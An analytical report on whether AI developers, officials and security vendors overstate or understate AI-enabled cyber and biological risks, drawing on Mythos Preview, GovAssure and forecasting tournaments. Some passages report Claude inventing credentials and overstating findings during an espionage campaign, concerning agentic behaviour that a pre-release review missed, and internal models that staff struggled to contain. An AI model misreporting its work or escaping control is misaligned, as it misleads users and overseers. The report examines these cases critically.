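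Less is known about the American government's view. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, has published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro but doesn't seem to have published one of Mythos Preview. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether attackers could have exploited the vulnerabilities immediately. Outsiders can't examine classified systems, so the episode adds little to the public evidence about how large an advance the model was.

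The outside results support Anthropic's warning about its model's ability to build attacks, but they do not settle how much of the surge in discovered flaws was due to the model. They also show how quickly such a warning can come to apply to other developers' models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built so far.

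### The espionage campaign of 2025

No outsider could test Anthropic's most disputed claim. In November 2025 the company announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

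The 80% to 90% is Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work, inferred from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Its report gives two examples. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes; in the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Pairing the low ends of these ranges, and then the high ends, puts people's share of the working time at about 3% to 5%, less than the 10% to 20% that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. The share depends on how one measures work. Neither figure measures how much more the spies could do with Claude than with their usual tools.

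Critics objected most strongly to the lack of evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Investigators usually publish these so that other organisations can check whether the same group attacked them. A security specialist known as djnn complained that little of the report was verifiable, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The article adds that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had included such indicators in a report on another group using language models. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people may have seen more evidence, but everyone else has to rely on the company's account.

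Other critics questioned how much the AI had done by itself. Researchers quoted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that AI agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help and did little more than older hacking tools. Later evidence has weakened this objection more than the complaint about missing evidence. Five months later, AISI reported that two Claude models could each complete, on average, at least half of its 32-step attack without help. This makes Anthropic's account more believable, though it doesn't establish what an older model did in September 2025.

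Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing. Security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta also had a stake, because it released open models and stood to lose from such rules.

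Toby Murray, a security academic at the University of Melbourne, took a more moderate view in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025). He agreed that important details were missing and found the claims unsurprising, since many tasks in a break-in resemble the programming that Claude Code already does. He still expected AI-enabled attacks to continue and thought organisations should invest in security. Murray discloses funding from the Department of Defence and past funding from Google and Facebook.

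The charge that the report was unsurprising weakens the charge that it was exaggerated. If Claude Code could obviously do such work, spies probably did use it this way, and the exaggeration would be in calling the campaign a fundamental change. The report also includes the admission that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. A company interested only in making its product look powerful would have had good reason to leave this out.

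On the other hand, Anthropic had exaggerated before. The Stack reports that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then its head of security, claimed that Claude Opus could find complex software flaws with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, noticed that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton replied that the post was meant for a broad, non-expert audience. This episode is clearer evidence of overstatement than anything in the espionage dispute, because Clinton published an example that outsiders could check.

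Anthropic says it published the espionage case to help others strengthen their defences. In the report, it also asks why it should keep developing models that people can misuse in this way, and answers that defenders need the same abilities. That may well be right, but one would also expect that answer from a company that sells the models to defenders and, unknowingly, to attackers.

### Warnings as publicity

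Because their incentives are mixed, developers would be expected to exaggerate the danger of AI in general and of future models, but play down the danger of models they are about to release. There is some support for the exaggeration, since company leaders forecast faster progress than LEAP's panel does. Mythos Preview is harder to fit to this expectation because Anthropic called a finished model dangerous and then restricted it.

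Keeping a model from the public can be excellent publicity because it suggests the model is powerful, but it also loses the company sales. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the restricted release as "public-spirited", noting that Anthropic had also briefed the government and worked with other companies on repairs. Anthropic may have wanted both to gain publicity and to protect the public, and the decision alone can't separate these motives. A better test is whether outsiders found the model weaker than Anthropic had said, and they didn't find it weaker at building attacks.

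The open letter of August 27, 2026 is more like the general warnings that the prediction describes. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others called on governments and technology companies to act quickly (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026). They warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-driven attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*, 2026).

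Several of the companies that signed the letter sell AI, cloud computing or security products that worried organisations might buy, so it suited them commercially. But The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) describes the letter as signalling doubt about whether AI models can be controlled, which a developer trying to avoid regulation would have little reason to raise. The letter was also not much more urgent than AISI's advice in April that investing in cyber defence immediately was "vital". AISI's agreement is only moderately reassuring, though, because on the usual account of incentives a government body would also be expected to give high risk estimates. The letter's central phrase, a limited window, is also hard to check because it could mean months or years.

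### Who decides that a model is safe enough

Developers have the most room to understate danger when they judge a model before release. Each developer writes a safety framework that sets danger thresholds, usually with stricter safeguards for models that cross them. The company then chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The immigration researchers had a similar freedom to choose their methods, which let them reach such different answers, but an AI company is also harmed by an unwelcome answer.

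In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His agreement is some evidence for Anthropic's judgment, but an outsider working from published results can only assess the tests that the company chose to run and describe.

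Anthropic doesn't always decide in its own favour. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that already exist. But a company has less to lose by being cautious about a threshold it already has the safeguards to meet, so the higher threshold is a better test of whether commercial pressure affects its judgement. One decision on that threshold, which an outside commentator agreed with, is too little evidence to show bias.

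Early tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview missed some concerning behaviour. In its risk report, Anthropic described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released, meaning the one that most reliably acts as its developers intend, with a caveat about behaviour it shared with Claude Opus 4.6. The company had introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, while it was monitoring internal use. It had worried about long tasks on connected systems, which are hard to test thoroughly in 24 hours.

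The review gave too favourable a picture, but incentives may not have been the cause. Any assessor with one day would probably have missed behaviour that takes longer to appear. Incentives could still have influenced the choice of 24 hours, since a longer review would have delayed a valuable tool. Anthropic itself disclosed the failure, which counts against deliberate understatement.

A developer that describes its unreleased models as dangerous and its released models as acceptable may be playing down the risks of its products, or it may be judging every model correctly and withholding the dangerous ones. Outsiders could tell which only by testing both kinds of model.

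Reports from inside the companies suggest that this gap is large. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

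This is the best evidence that developers' public statements describe less danger than some of their staff see, but "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. Frightened employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones do, which is another source of selection bias. The employees were worried about unreleased models, whereas a company's release documents mostly describe the model that customers can buy. The employees' fears and the documents could both be accurate, and the public would still underestimate the danger of what the companies had built.

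OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Employees work with these models before the public does, so a danger estimate that begins on the day of public release leaves out the risk from internal use.

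## Do officials rate the threat and their own readiness differently from outsiders?

British officials describe the threat of AI-assisted attacks in much the same terms as security companies do, though they hedge more. There is better evidence of a gap on readiness, because independent assessors have checked British departments' ratings of their own cybersecurity and found them too generous. Those checks cover computer security in general, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for AI.

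### How the NCSC words its forecasts

In May 2025 Britain's NCSC forecast how AI would affect computer break-ins up to 2027. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Its authors use fixed terms, each of which stands for a range of probabilities on a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share:

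| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of a break-in more effective and efficient | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI tools give more states and groups the means to break in | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40% to 50% |
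| Someone develops advanced attacks that run from start to finish without people | Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for defence | Remote chance | 5% or less |

The six key judgements at the front of the assessment contain seven of these terms, five of which are "almost certainly". Most of those five predictions would be hard to get wrong, even though they sound alarming. For example, AI would make parts of a cyber intrusion more efficient even if it saved each attacker only an hour a week. The NCSC also predicts more frequent and more intense attacks but doesn't estimate how many more or how much worse, so a reader learns only that it expects AI to help attackers to some degree.

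The judgement about full automation is much easier to test and is one of the least alarming. An agency trying to frighten ministers into giving it a larger budget could have called fully automated attacks a realistic possibility. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that government bodies give high threat estimates, because the NCSC's other forecasts are too vague for anyone to show that they were exaggerated.

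The warnings also didn't become more certain with each edition. In January 2024 the NCSC said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. In 2025 it called a rise in the volume and impact of intrusions "highly likely", but still called a rise in the "frequency and intensity" of threats almost certain. "Volume and impact" means nearly the same as "frequency and intensity", so readers probably can't learn much from the choice between "highly likely" and "almost certain".

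Officials tend to leave out probabilities when they speak. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that AI "will not create new threats" but will make existing ones worse. Two months later the NCSC wrote that it was highly likely that AI would improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, and warned that technical surprise was likely. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, had sounded more alarmed in December 2024, when he said people were widely underestimating the risk to Britain.

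Outsiders have little to check these statements against. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) notes that no public data show how many attacks central government suffers or how severe they are. Attack reports to the NCSC fell by 3% in the year to August 2024, to 1,957. Central government's breach reports to the data-protection regulator rose by about 75% over a similar period, to as many as 114. Either change could have happened because organisations became more or less willing to report.

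The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre describes the risks to public bodies that adopt AI through five invented scenarios, but gives no probabilities. In one scenario, a criminal takes over the AI agents that process tax filings and makes them pay fraudulent refunds at scale. The scenarios may well help managers plan safeguards, but without probabilities, nobody can compare them with a vendor's estimate or show later that they were too pessimistic.

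### What companies said about the same threat

Some security companies responded to the NCSC's 2025 forecast by repeating it with less hedging. Intertek, which sells security testing and assurance, writes in *NCSC assesses impact of AI on cyber threats to 2027* that the NCSC "predicts" a shorter time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers, and then offers its own services. In Startups Magazine, Andy Ward of the vendor Absolute Security said that AI was speeding up attacks and making them more sophisticated. Both companies were commenting on the NCSC's work, and the NCSC uses information from industry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached its view separately.

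An official and a company executive took questions on the same subject at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, which allows a more direct comparison. The National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records testimony from Michael Brunton-Spall, deputy director of cyber services in the Government Cyber Unit, and Oliver Neuberger, who leads a cybersecurity practice at the consultancy Accenture. A member of the House of Lords asked about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

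Neuberger had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but called the model "just one advance in a series of steps". He did say AI had greatly changed the search for unknown flaws. He also thought public debate had sometimes overstated the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. Brunton-Spall agreed with him about AI, describing a change in the pace of attacks rather than a sudden change in what attackers could do. Two people can't represent their professions. Brunton-Spall also spoke second and opened by agreeing, so the two may have differed more than they showed.

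Brunton-Spall's account was more reassuring than the published evidence in one respect. He told the committee that the model didn't seem to find new ways into well-secured networks, whereas the AI Security Institute had said its tests couldn't show whether the model could attack such networks. His statement supports the government's advice to organisations to get the basics of security right. But he may have seen unpublished results, or simplified a technical finding in a spoken answer.

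The usual defence of an official estimate that outsiders find too high is that officials have access to secret information. That isn't needed to explain these statements, since the officials and the companies said much the same thing. If they ever disagreed sharply, the public would have no way to tell whether secret information or bias explained the difference.

### Departments and their independent assessors

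Before 2023, British departments rated their own cyber security every year and nobody outside checked their answers. Officials at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, used these ratings to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum standard in 2022. In April 2023 they introduced GovAssure. A department chooses some of its critical systems, scores each one against the National Cyber Security Centre's framework, and supplies evidence. An independent assessor then reviews the scores and the evidence.

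This comparison is close to ideal because the insider and the outsider rate the same system by the same standard. Differences in definitions or in the choice of cases therefore can't explain a gap between their ratings.

In the scheme's first year, which ended in July 2024, 35 organisations scored 72 systems and assessors reviewed 58 of them. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending independently of the government, reports that departments "largely overestimated" their resilience, especially the less mature departments. Common weaknesses included keeping track of equipment and software, monitoring systems for intruders and planning how to respond to an attack.

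The auditors don't give the size of the overestimate, and "largely" could mean that most departments were too optimistic or that they were too optimistic by a wide margin. Devine's testimony suggests a wide margin, since he told the Public Accounts Committee that officials had not expected the gap between departments' scores and the assessors' to be "so great". Outsiders can't work out the figure because anyone who wants the report on the first year's lessons must write from a government address, according to the Cabinet Office's *GovAssure* page.

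In Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*, MPs describe resilience as "substantially lower" than the Cabinet Office had expected. Some of this shortfall comes from a change in the standard. Bella Powell, the government's cyber director, told MPs that far fewer than a quarter of organisations reached the levels GovAssure requires, and that the old standard had demanded much less. A department could therefore have rated itself honestly under both standards, passing the old one and failing the new one.

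The finding that less mature departments overrate themselves more also needs care. Powell identified the mature organisations by their higher scores from assessors, and those scores are also used to calculate the gap between self-ratings and assessments. Suppose two equally secure departments both give themselves 60 out of 100, but a harsh assessor gives the first 50 and a lenient one gives the second 70. The first department will look both less mature and overconfident, purely because of assessor error. Random error can create the link with maturity, but it can't explain why departments scored themselves too high on average.

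Poor record-keeping might explain some of the average gap. Assessors can give credit only for what a department can show, so a department with good security and bad paperwork would lose marks. But assessors also see the department's own score before they give theirs. In the UK government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), a sample report for the 2025–26 round, the assessor still reviews a self-assessment. People who see someone else's number first tend to stay close to it, so the gap might have been larger if assessors had scored systems without seeing the department's rating.

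GovAssure also leaves out "legacy" systems, the outdated technology that departments still use, which are probably the weakest. Departments reported at least 228 of these systems in March 2024, and 28% had the highest risk rating. By January 2025 the count had reached 319, with about a quarter in the highest category. These ratings are based on departments' own reports. If departments rated their legacy systems as generously as they rated the systems that assessors checked, the true share at high risk is larger.

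Australia's government also suspects that agencies overrate their own security. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that the government will pilot checks on agencies' security ratings for 2024–25 to counter the "optimism bias commonly associated with self-assessment". The results would show whether the British finding holds in Australia.

### Who gains from admitting weakness

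Departments scored their own security higher than their assessors did, so the chance to get more money by admitting weaknesses was not their strongest motive. Low scores could have helped them make a case for funding. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told MPs that the government was using GovAssure to show ministers how much risk they could pay to remove in the next spending review. But the National Audit Office found that some departments had cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities, so more money for security may not have been what their leaders wanted most.

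Fear of blame fits the evidence better. Little said that officials hesitate to report problems because they expect to be "hauled in front of a Committee to be told off", and accepted that concern for reputation can stop departments from sharing details of attacks. But officials who were honestly optimistic would give the same scores. A team that has spent two years improving a system knows about the improvements but may not know about the flaws it missed. The published results can't distinguish this optimism from the effect of fearing blame.

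Officials at the centre of government, by contrast, mostly rate other people's work. In the UK's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), ministers call the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high" and announce more than £210 million of central investment behind the new Government Cyber Unit. Brunton-Spall, who works for that unit, told the Lords committee about "extremely low levels of resilience" across departments and the wider public sector, and poor ratings like these strengthen the case for the unit.

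This goes against the prediction that government bodies rate government readiness high. The prediction holds for departments that score their own systems, but not for the central officials who oversee them. A fairer test of central officials is how they rate their own programme. In March 2025 Powell told MPs that the target of making the whole public sector resilient to known attacks by 2030 was very ambitious but achievable if the government moved "further and faster". Ten months later, ministers announced that the government could not meet the target.

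Powell had attached a condition, so the answer wasn't strictly wrong, but it was optimistic, as one would expect. The later admission may have been politically easier because a previous government had set the target in 2022 and ministers could blame the shortfall on years of underinvestment.

The central officials' harsh view of departments may also be correct. The independent assessors' findings support it, and so do the auditors', although the auditors relied on GovAssure data and didn't retest the systems. The auditors also have an interest in finding problems, since that is how an audit office shows its worth. Evidence from actual attacks, such as a record of which systems were later broken into, would help check these judgments, but some departments are reluctant to share details of their incidents even with the rest of government.

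### Confidence by sector and by job

Officials seem more willing to report weakness in a survey than in a formal assessment of their own systems. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, an annual survey produced with Accenture, 23% of public-sector organisations said they had insufficient cyber resilience. Public-sector respondents were also markedly less confident than others in their country's preparedness. Among all respondents, 31% had low confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major incident, up from 26% a year earlier.

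The public-sector answers are the opposite of what we would expect if officials always defended their record. Survey answers are combined into a percentage, whereas a bad GovAssure score is tied to a particular department, whose head may have to explain it. Public-sector staff may also know more about their country's weaknesses than people in private companies. The survey can't show which group is closer to the truth, because it includes no independent rating of any country.

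Confidence varied far more by region. In the Middle East and North Africa, 84% of respondents said they were highly confident in their country's ability to protect critical infrastructure, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Some of this difference may reflect better defences, and some may reflect how comfortable people feel about criticising their government, which is a problem for any survey that compares officials across countries.

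The survey also found that chief executives ranked cyber-enabled fraud as their top concern, while chief information security officers, who run a company's defences, worried most about ransomware and supply chain resilience. Each group ranked highest the kind of problem it would probably be held responsible for. Differences between companies could explain part of this, unless both groups came from the same companies. Still, the result suggests that sorting people only by employer, as LEAP did, can miss differences between colleagues.

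### Readiness for AI in particular

GovAssure measures AI readiness only indirectly. The NCSC expects AI to help attackers exploit known flaws in systems that nobody has updated, so a department that can't keep track of its software is badly prepared for AI-assisted attacks as well as ordinary ones. But a good score would be weak evidence that the department could spot a faked video call from a minister or stop an AI agent from leaking citizens' records.

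NCSC-IE asked representatives of Irish public bodies about AI directly, but only 12 of the 77 it invited replied. Three-quarters of those who replied said their organisations had policies and some basic security controls for AI. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, and people from better-prepared bodies may have been more willing to reply.

From these answers and a set of interviews, NCSC-IE concluded that the maturity of AI security remained low. That is consistent with the respondents' own answers, because a body can have basic controls and still be immature, and NCSC-IE didn't inspect anyone's systems. The respondents weren't complacent, as 11 of the 12 were worried about "shadow AI", which is staff using AI tools without permission. Six named a lack of skilled staff as an obstacle to using AI securely and only one named budget or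 resources, so there is little sign that they exaggerated their problems to get money.

The closest British comparison on AI is between two statements from spring 2025. Devine told MPs that officials were "pretty confident" they understood the risks of introducing AI into government and would not create new vulnerabilities. Two months later the NCSC judged that the spread of AI through the country's technology, particularly critical infrastructure, almost certainly gives attackers more to target. The NCSC was assessing the whole country, so both could be right if the government adopts AI more carefully than everyone else. But the more confident statement came from Devine, who was responsible for government security and would have had to answer for a failure.

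Brunton-Spall's evidence to the Lords contains a similar contrast. He rated departments' resilience, which assessors had measured, as very low. He also called the AI Security Institute "the most advanced government capability in the world", but offered no ranking to support this. When a member asked whether this capability was ahead of China's, he said he had no information on that.

International rankings of AI readiness don't fill this gap. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, mainly measures how well placed a government is to use AI. Countries score higher for things like national strategies, digital infrastructure and the capacity to adopt the technology. Some of these would help against misuse, since skilled technical staff can defend systems as well as build them. But wider adoption also gives attackers more targets, so a change that raises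 a country's rank could leave it more exposed.

A published strategy is especially weak evidence of readiness. Britain had a strategy for AI by 2021 and one for government cybersecurity by January 2022. Three years after the cybersecurity strategy, the National Audit Office found that officials still had no plan setting out what departments had to do to implement it, or by when.

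## Whose estimates have events borne out?

Events haven't vindicated any one group. Experts and generalist forecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, and both later overestimated how much it would help untrained people in a laboratory. The agencies and companies that had warned of a rise in AI-assisted attacks were right about its timing, autumn 2026, but the attacks used familiar techniques, as others had expected.

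### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The institute reports that it had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

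The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules.

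On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
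| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four ratios between the columns suggests that the experts' forecasts fit the results about 65 times as well. But the four outcomes all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and this is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

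The climate questions are another reason not to conclude that experts had better judgement. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts overestimated it by more. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

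Accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with participants' estimates of long-run risk, so the results give little reason to trust either people who fear an AI catastrophe or people who dismiss one. The tournament also grouped participants by expertise and forecasting record, so it can't show whether vendors, developers or officials forecast better.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

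If general worry pushes estimates up, these respondents should have overestimated the danger:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to high | 30% chance | Yes |
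| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents underestimated AI's hacking ability by 20 points and thought the higher weapons rating was unlikely. Their largest overestimate was of how much other people would worry. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

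Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Developers published them anyway, so allowing for this incentive made those respondents' forecasts worse.

The two risk levels are weaker evidence than the test scores, because OpenAI assigns the levels itself. It raised its weapons rating, so it did not always choose the more comfortable answer, but the higher rating doesn't show that anyone came closer to making a weapon.

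### A state attack that did not happen

In December 2025 the research institute RAND asked forecasters about a much more serious event. Its question, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025), covered disruption to critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. Their final combined probability was 4%, and the event did not happen.

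The crowd's final forecast gave a 4% chance of an attack, and none happened, but one half-year without an attack is weak evidence about a small probability. Someone who had said 15% would also have expected no attack. The result favours 4% over 15% by only 96 to 85, the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts gave to no attack. The 4% was also recorded just before the question closed, when little time remained for an attack.

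A "yes" required substantial use of AI, a credible link to a state, and measurable disruption, such as a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million. Spying and blocked attacks did not count. The question's background section cited a survey in which half of respondents at infrastructure organisations reported an AI-powered attack within the past year. That finding is consistent with the "no", since an organisation can be attacked without losing service.

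State attacks on infrastructure were common. Britain's NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, Computer Weekly reports, and the NCSC's head attributed three-quarters of attacks on infrastructure over the past year to hostile states. Some of the attackers may have used AI without anyone detecting it, so the "no" means only that no public report met all three conditions.

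### From a biology test to a laboratory

Forecasts about biological weapons have had a better test, because researchers ran an experiment on one of the steps between a capable model and an epidemic. Before that experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

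Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk had therefore risen fivefold while they still expected the condition to be years away. They also thought safeguards could reverse most of such an increase. They estimated the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if developers also blocked jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

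Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models that do well on such tests help beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without instruction on tasks that model the production of a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

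The trial is good evidence against a large effect of mid-2025 models on typical beginners. Participants could use o3, which matched expert virologists on a written test, but this did not make novices much more successful in the lab. Models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required detailed genetic work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

A moderate effect remains possible. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied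 success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the results were in, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The trial also can't show how much AI helps someone with training, how much newer models help, or whether a beginner could set up a laboratory, since the researchers supplied one. It measured how novices performed on average, but a single capable person or group could start an epidemic. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, which had a representative on the board that authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know which group they came from, so a sponsor had little room to influence the main result.

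Before the results came out, 77 forecasters had predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median answers with the outcome:

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
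| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, but this ranking depends mostly on how hard people thought the work was. The dispute is about uplift, and dividing the second column by the first gives a rough forecast of it. By this measure, superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while virologists expected it to raise the rate by a third. The virologists' ratio is closer to the observed ratio of 0.79 and almost matches the pooled estimate. With 17 virologists, neither ranking is secure, and none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

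Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small given how surprising the results were, but it was reasonable if most of the risk comes from people who already have laboratory skills.

Forecasters in this field had thus underestimated what models could do in tests and overestimated what beginners could do with them. A general bias towards alarm or reassurance would not explain both errors, but overestimating how closely test scores track practical help would explain the second. What happens in 2028 will probably not show which epidemic forecasts were right, because a year without such an epidemic is very likely either way. The chance is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%.

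### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that take a goal from a person, divide it into steps, run hacking tools and choose what to try next. Martin reports that the agency found these programs fast, thorough and cheap, but also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The agency said the tools inside them offered "no new capability", but also described the frameworks as an uplift. Both statements are correct if uplift includes speed and scale, as it does for anyone defending a network.

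Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is more than seven times the daily rate in spring. AI may well have played a part in many of these breaches, as suspected, but the number of reports can't confirm it. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports.

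The FBI followed with a public warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the bureau as saying that "SI-enabled campaigns" had targeted organisations worldwide since at least October. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which an executive order required the bureau to use in place of "AI". The wording is therefore clearly an effect of institutional position and is not evidence of how capable the tools were.

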